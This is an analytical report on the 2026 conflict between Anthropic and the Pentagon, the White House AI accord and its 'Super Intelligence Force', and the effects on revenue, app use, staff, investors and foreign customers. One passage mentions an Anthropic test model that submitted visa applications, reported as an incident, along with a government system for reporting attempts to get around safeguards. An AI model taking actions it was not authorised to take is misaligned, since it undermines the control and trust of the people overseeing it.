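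Anthropic signed the most prominent AI agreement of the year four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk, so its exclusion from military work didn't keep it out. It signed the same text as OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the text gave those favoured labs no visible advantage. But signing didn't end Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which confirmed the following week that it had stopped using Claude.

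The accord was a modest result compared with what the labs had asked for. Earlier that month, Amodei had publicly called for slower development, and Altman and Musk had backed him, but the accord didn't slow anyone down. Trump dismissed such concerns as the work of "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He also ruled out the federal regulation that some industry leaders had asked for, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

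Three rival chief executives had publicly agreed on the main point, and two of them signed the accord with the president in person. They still got only measures they could have adopted without him. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord may change more at companies that had promised less. The accord is the best evidence so far that access to the president won't get a lab a policy he has decided against.

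The labs also can't easily slow down together by private agreement. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, which may be one reason OpenAI lobbied for legal protection for companies that share information. The accord commits the signers to meet regularly and set safety standards, but a one-page voluntary agreement can't exempt them from antitrust law.

### What has happened under the accord

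On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had accused Anthropic of lying.

The group first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

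Clayton will run a working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director. He told CNBC, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), that the first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing it. He has pointed to finance as a model, because regulators and banks worked out together how to measure risk. Following that model would bring labs and officials closer, but such arrangements carry a risk of regulatory capture.

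Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The group's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anthropic may therefore have to send early and possibly embarrassing warnings to an official it fought for most of the year. A lab could reasonably hesitate to do this, but the system will be useful only if labs report problems before they fully understand them.

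On 3 December officials met representatives of all six companies and set deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

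These commitments are more precise than those on the original page, and outsiders can check some of them. But a company could meet every date without publishing any of its auditor's findings. The same White House statement said the companies had joined officials in repeating the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. That view may be correct, but a lab that helps officials reassure the public will find it harder to contradict them later.

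The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but the companies have reasons to comply. Ferguson's FTC has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could restrict a model within days. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. That would be a much larger change and hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to regulate.

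### The charge that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators

Anthropic's campaign for rules has led to the accusation that it wants them for its own benefit. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups.

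Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also listed policies on which Anthropic agreed with the administration, and argued that the company had given up revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control.

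Sacks's claim about responsibility is weak, at least for California. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and its contents came largely from the report Newsom had commissioned. Anthropic joined the effort only after legislators had made most of the cuts. The law also fits poorly with George Stigler's theory that industries use regulation to keep out newcomers, since a small company that trains a very large model has to publish only basic information and most start-ups have no duties under the law.

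Anthropic has a commercial interest in the law, and said so fairly openly. It warned that without common rules, labs might "dial back" their safety work to compete. If Anthropic already publishes its safety policies, a law that makes its rivals do the same costs them more than it costs Anthropic. Such a law may also be good policy, and a rule that benefits both the company and the public isn't capture as Wei and colleagues use the term.

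Public First is stronger evidence than SB 53 for the charge made by Sacks, who has since left his post. The network, whose donors include Amodei, has spent tens of millions of dollars to elect legislators who may soon write rules for Anthropic and its competitors. If those legislators adopt expensive requirements that only the largest labs can meet, Sacks will have been at least partly right. So far, the network's candidates have enacted nothing in Congress that settles the matter.

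OpenAI now faces the same suspicion. One critic told Fortune (2026) that its proposals to toughen SB 53 would raise costs for new developers and give established companies a regulatory "moat". In 2025 OpenAI itself argued that smaller firms shouldn't carry burdens meant for larger ones. Most new developers will be exempt from any added security rules if California keeps the $500 million threshold, but if it applies the rules to every developer, OpenAI will have obtained a law that its smaller competitors may struggle to afford to follow.

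## Effects on customers, staff and public standing

Customers, employees and investors can choose between labs, so they can reward or punish a lab for how it deals with a government. They had two decisions to react to on 27 February 2026, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because of the limits it set and OpenAI agreed to take that work on.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic had little direct government revenue to lose. The Pentagon paid it $2 million in 2025, according to contracting records cited in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), and its first State Department deal was worth $19,000. In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

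Most of the money at risk came from future government sales and from companies that also work for the military. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates that three Anthropic executives gave the California court in March.

| Business affected | Amount | What had happened by March |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
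| All public sector sales expected in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | At risk if defence contractors cut ties |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million in hoped-for sales | The partner had switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One other contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology customer | $5 million | The customer had halved a $10 million contract |
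| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | A forecast |

The four deals in the table come to about $300 million, most of it from business Anthropic hoped to win. The "multiple billions" figure was a forecast by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who tried to allow for how many customers would take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. On that reading, no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that such a ban would be "a death blow" because it would cut Anthropic off from partners as large as Amazon.

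The government never enforced a ban that broad, and Judge Lin blocked its actions within a month. Rao's forecast assumed the actions would stand, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't prove that he exaggerated.

He and his colleagues had a reason to stress the danger, because they were asking a judge for urgent help. Anthropic stressed to its customers how little the designation covered, telling them that it applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War". Each audience heard the version that helped Anthropic most, but both versions could be true, because a narrow rule can still frighten people. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts, and the financial technology firm blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon for its smaller contract.

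By October the claim had become firmer. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that, according to Anthropic, the blacklisting "has cost it billions of dollars in lost business". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate, not an award of damages. The figure may also be a loose summary of the March forecast. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses". Companies usually write about risks that cautiously, so this doesn't contradict the larger claim, but outsiders have no itemised account to check that claim against.

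### Revenue after the refusal

Anthropic grew fast in the months after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion in late February. It reached $81 billion by 31 October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The number of customers that had brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from around 1,500 in 2025 to more than 11,900 by the end of September.

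The refusal didn't ruin Anthropic, but that doesn't mean it helped. The company's sales were already surging, and it had several popular products, when the dispute peaked. Much of its revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. A firm that wants to write software faster has good reason to buy Claude, whatever it thinks about autonomous weapons.

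OpenAI made the opposite choice and also grew. According to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI credited its GPT-6 Astra model for the faster growth. OpenAI's growth makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's growth to its refusal.

Growth this fast can also hide a large loss. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October. At that pace, if it permanently lost customers worth $3 billion a year, it would make up the loss in about nine days. It could therefore have lost billions because of the Pentagon and still have reported record sales.

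A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work. If sales to both groups had grown at the same rate before February and sales to the contractors then fell behind, the gap would give a reasonable estimate of the lost revenue. Anthropic probably has the data to do this.

Some of the damage may also appear later. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection. For example, a bank that runs its fraud checks on Claude might demand the right to leave without penalty if the government restricts the model. Anthropic would keep the customer, but the contract would be worth less.

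The prospectus also covers the export order in June, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. Anthropic warned that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome. The order had no known connection to the Pentagon dispute, so Anthropic's political risk should not all be attributed to its refusal of military terms.

Labs that stay close to government face a different risk, which is that they come to depend on it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, and that it could lose existing work and new opportunities if those relationships got worse. SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite services, so the warning isn't mainly about xAI. But it describes the kind of dependence that worries people who favour distance. Anthropic had little government revenue,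 which protected it from that problem.

### Downloads and uninstalls

Consumers reacted within hours. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February and the most popular across all phones on Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that some social media users were calling on people to drop ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal.

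The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the daily changes for American users.

| Change from the previous day | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
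| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on the Saturday, to almost four times Friday's number. This figure does not measure the share of users who left. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

The fall in ChatGPT's daily users was probably smaller than it looks in the table. Many people use it for work or school, so some of the Saturday drop would have happened anyway. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer American users than in the previous week. One-star reviews increased by 775% on the Saturday, but people can leave a bad review in a few seconds and keep using the app.

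Claude's percentage gain was much larger because it started with far fewer users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A boycott that had little effect on OpenAI could therefore have been very valuable to Anthropic. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, or 60% over the two days.

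Not all of this was a reaction to the Pentagon. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, several days before Amodei publicly refused the terms. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memories, which Lee suggests may have helped people switch. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9% over the same period. Google had also agreed in principle to lawful military use of its models, so anyone who moved to Gemini in protest may have been disappointed.

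Lee's figures stop on 3 March, so they show a sharp reaction over a few days, not a lasting change in habits. ChatGPT has since passed 1 billion users, according to a headline on *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines*, an article from the financial news site Invezz. The boycott didn't stop OpenAI's growth, though OpenAI might have grown more without the Pentagon deal. The publicity may have mattered more to Anthropic than the subscriptions, because its main customers are businesses.

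### What the public and politicians thought

Judging by the YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cited, the public broadly favoured letting AI companies restrict military use. But people can support that principle without knowing which lab applied it or caring enough to switch apps. The app data comes closer to measuring commitment, though it covers only people who already used these products.

Politicians and commentators were more divided, and not entirely along party lines. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought companies sometimes have to make concessions to the government but Anthropic's concerns had merit. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called it "applaudable" that a company had stood up for its ethics and business choices. Trump and his officials attacked Anthropic as left-wing, and one of its investors told Bloomberg Government that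 some backers feared it would seem hostile and anti-American.

Anthropic's reputation therefore became clearer more than it improved. That can help with sales to individuals, who can act on their own opinions. It helps less with large firms that have military contracts, where the person buying the software may admire Amodei but still have to ask the legal department whether using Claude is worth the trouble.

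### Employee protests in 2018 and 2026

The usual example of employees changing a lab's relationship with the military is Google's work on Project Maven. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's defence work, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

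Google gave the employees what they asked for, but other companies continued the project, and by 2026 Palantir's Maven software was running on Claude. This is good evidence for the replacement argument, at least over several years. The protest also led to the weapons pledge that Google later dropped.

In February 2026, employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic and asking the heads of their own companies to hold to the same limits. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each lab afraid that another would give in first, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as Invezz reported.

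The employees' open letter could make a joint refusal more likely by showing each company that its rivals' staff would support one. But employees can't commit their employers to anything, and neither Altman nor Google's chief executive signed the letter.

The letter may also have come too late. It urged the labs to "continue refusing" the Pentagon's demands, but Mint's *‘Woke’ AI spat escalates between Pentagon and Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael had already said on 17 February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed in principle to all lawful uses. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, so he had a reason to make it feel isolated. But if he was right, the employees were asking their companies to hold a position those companies had already given up.

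Altman told OpenAI's staff that he wanted to "help de-escalate things", and the company signed its own agreement on 27 February. Three days later, it added stronger language on surveillance. Employees may have contributed to that change, but so may the uninstalls, the bad reviews and lawyers' criticism of the first version. All of this happened over one weekend, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects.

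The 2018 protest probably did better because the employees were asking for less. Google could leave Maven without losing much revenue, and no one had threatened to exclude it from all federal work. A lab that joined Anthropic in February 2026 risked the same punishment, and its executives could see that Anthropic had not persuaded the Pentagon. Attitudes in the industry had changed too. At a defence technology event that month, a speaker got a laugh by naming Anthropic as the company that still wasn't on board.

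It will be difficult to tell whether the refusal helps Anthropic hire or keep staff. The company's listing in November was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, The Paypers reports. An engineer who joined in the summer of 2026 might have admired Anthropic's red lines, but might also have wanted shares before it went public. In its prospectus, Anthropic listed employees among the people who could think less of it because of conflict with the government, so it doesn't assume that such conflict will always improve its standing with staff.

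### Investors

Supporters of close engagement could point to 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The firm considered investing in Anthropic early in 2026 but declined for ideological reasons, according to people familiar with the decision. It objected to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation, the former Biden officials on its staff and its leaders' criticism of President Trump.

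That is weak evidence about what a lab loses by refusing the Pentagon. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 18 February, more than a week before the refusal, and none of the reported objections was about the limits on military use. Mint's *Trump Jr.-linked 1789 Capital surges from $200M to $3.5B* reports that 1789 Capital has also invested in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The firm had been considering a nine-figure investment in Anthropic, at most about 3% of the $30 billion Anthropic was raising. Anthropic filled the round anyway, with money from Singapore's GIC, Coatue and the Founders Fund, whose co-founder Peter Thiel is friendly to the defence industry.

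After the refusal, some existing investors worried about Anthropic's brand, while others supported the company or pointed out how little it earned from the government. Several investors told Bloomberg Government that colleagues who disagreed had stayed quiet because Amodei controls the company and Anthropic was one of their best investments. Public support from investors may therefore overstate how many agreed with him.

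Dean Ball predicted that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic if Hegseth got his way. Hegseth failed, and by November the companies were more closely tied to Anthropic than ever. Amazon owned nearly 15% of it and Google about 13%. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD were among the buyers of another $26 billion of shares sold privately alongside the listing.

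Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, up from $380 billion in February. The listing was the largest in history, overtaking SpaceX's from five months earlier. Investors were evidently willing to put enormous sums into both Anthropic, which had fought the Pentagon, and SpaceX, which owned a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

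Prospective buyers seem to have worried more about Anthropic's accounts and the wider market than about the D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold the supply chain designation. In early October, about a week after the ruling, they still thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates later that month after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

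Investors may have already allowed for a defeat in court, or expected the full court to reverse it. A high share price also doesn't show that the refusal cost Anthropic nothing, since the company might have been worth even more without the dispute. But investors evidently didn't expect the Pentagon to cripple the company. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, was more concerned after the June export order. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," he told Fortune (2026), adding that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

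### Foreign customers and the 2013 surveillance disclosures

Foreign buyers have two reasons to worry about an American lab. If it is very close to Washington, they may fear that American intelligence agencies will get their data. If it is in conflict with Washington, they may fear that officials will suddenly cut off its service. A hospital in Toronto that used Fable 5 in June lost access because of an order that the Canadian government had no part in.

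Keeping a distance from the Pentagon can ease the first fear but does little about the second. Anthropic, like every other US lab, is subject to American law. OpenAI has better relations with the administration, but its foreign customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6 while officials reviewed it.

The closest earlier case began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents about American surveillance. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. Many people expected foreign customers to abandon American cloud services.

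The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It based the lower figure on an eventual loss of about 10% of the foreign market, and the higher one on a loss of 20%. The forecast drew on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, also took account of American customers and foreign governments' own surveillance, and thought the total could reach $180 billion.

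Some customers left. The German government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon. The foundation said in 2015 that losses would probably exceed its original range, although it didn't give a new total. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, and American companies came to dominate the European market. As with Anthropic, fast growth can't rule out a large loss, because nobody knows how much more the companies would have sold without the leaks, but it does make the most extreme forecasts hard to believe.

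The forecasters probably gave too much weight to what angry customers said. Moving a company's data is expensive, and few European providers offered anything comparable. American firms also spent money to keep their customers, encrypting more data and building more data centres in Europe. Microsoft let a German company control access to some customers' data, though it later stopped offering this to new customers. Part of the cost of the leaks was therefore higher spending by American firms rather than lost sales.

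The legal effects lasted longer than the boycott. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of what Snowden had revealed. It struck down the replacement in 2020. A lab that becomes closely associated with American surveillance could likewise keep most of its foreign customers and still face years of trouble with foreign regulators.

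Foreign customers may find it easier to leave an AI lab than they did to leave a cloud provider. Many programs can switch from one model to another with modest changes, and open-weight models are an alternative that no American official can turn off. The quality of the best American models is still a strong reason to stay. But a foreign government that has both of the fears above can keep an open model ready as a backup, though it will probably be less capable, instead of having to decide which US lab has the right relationship with Washington.
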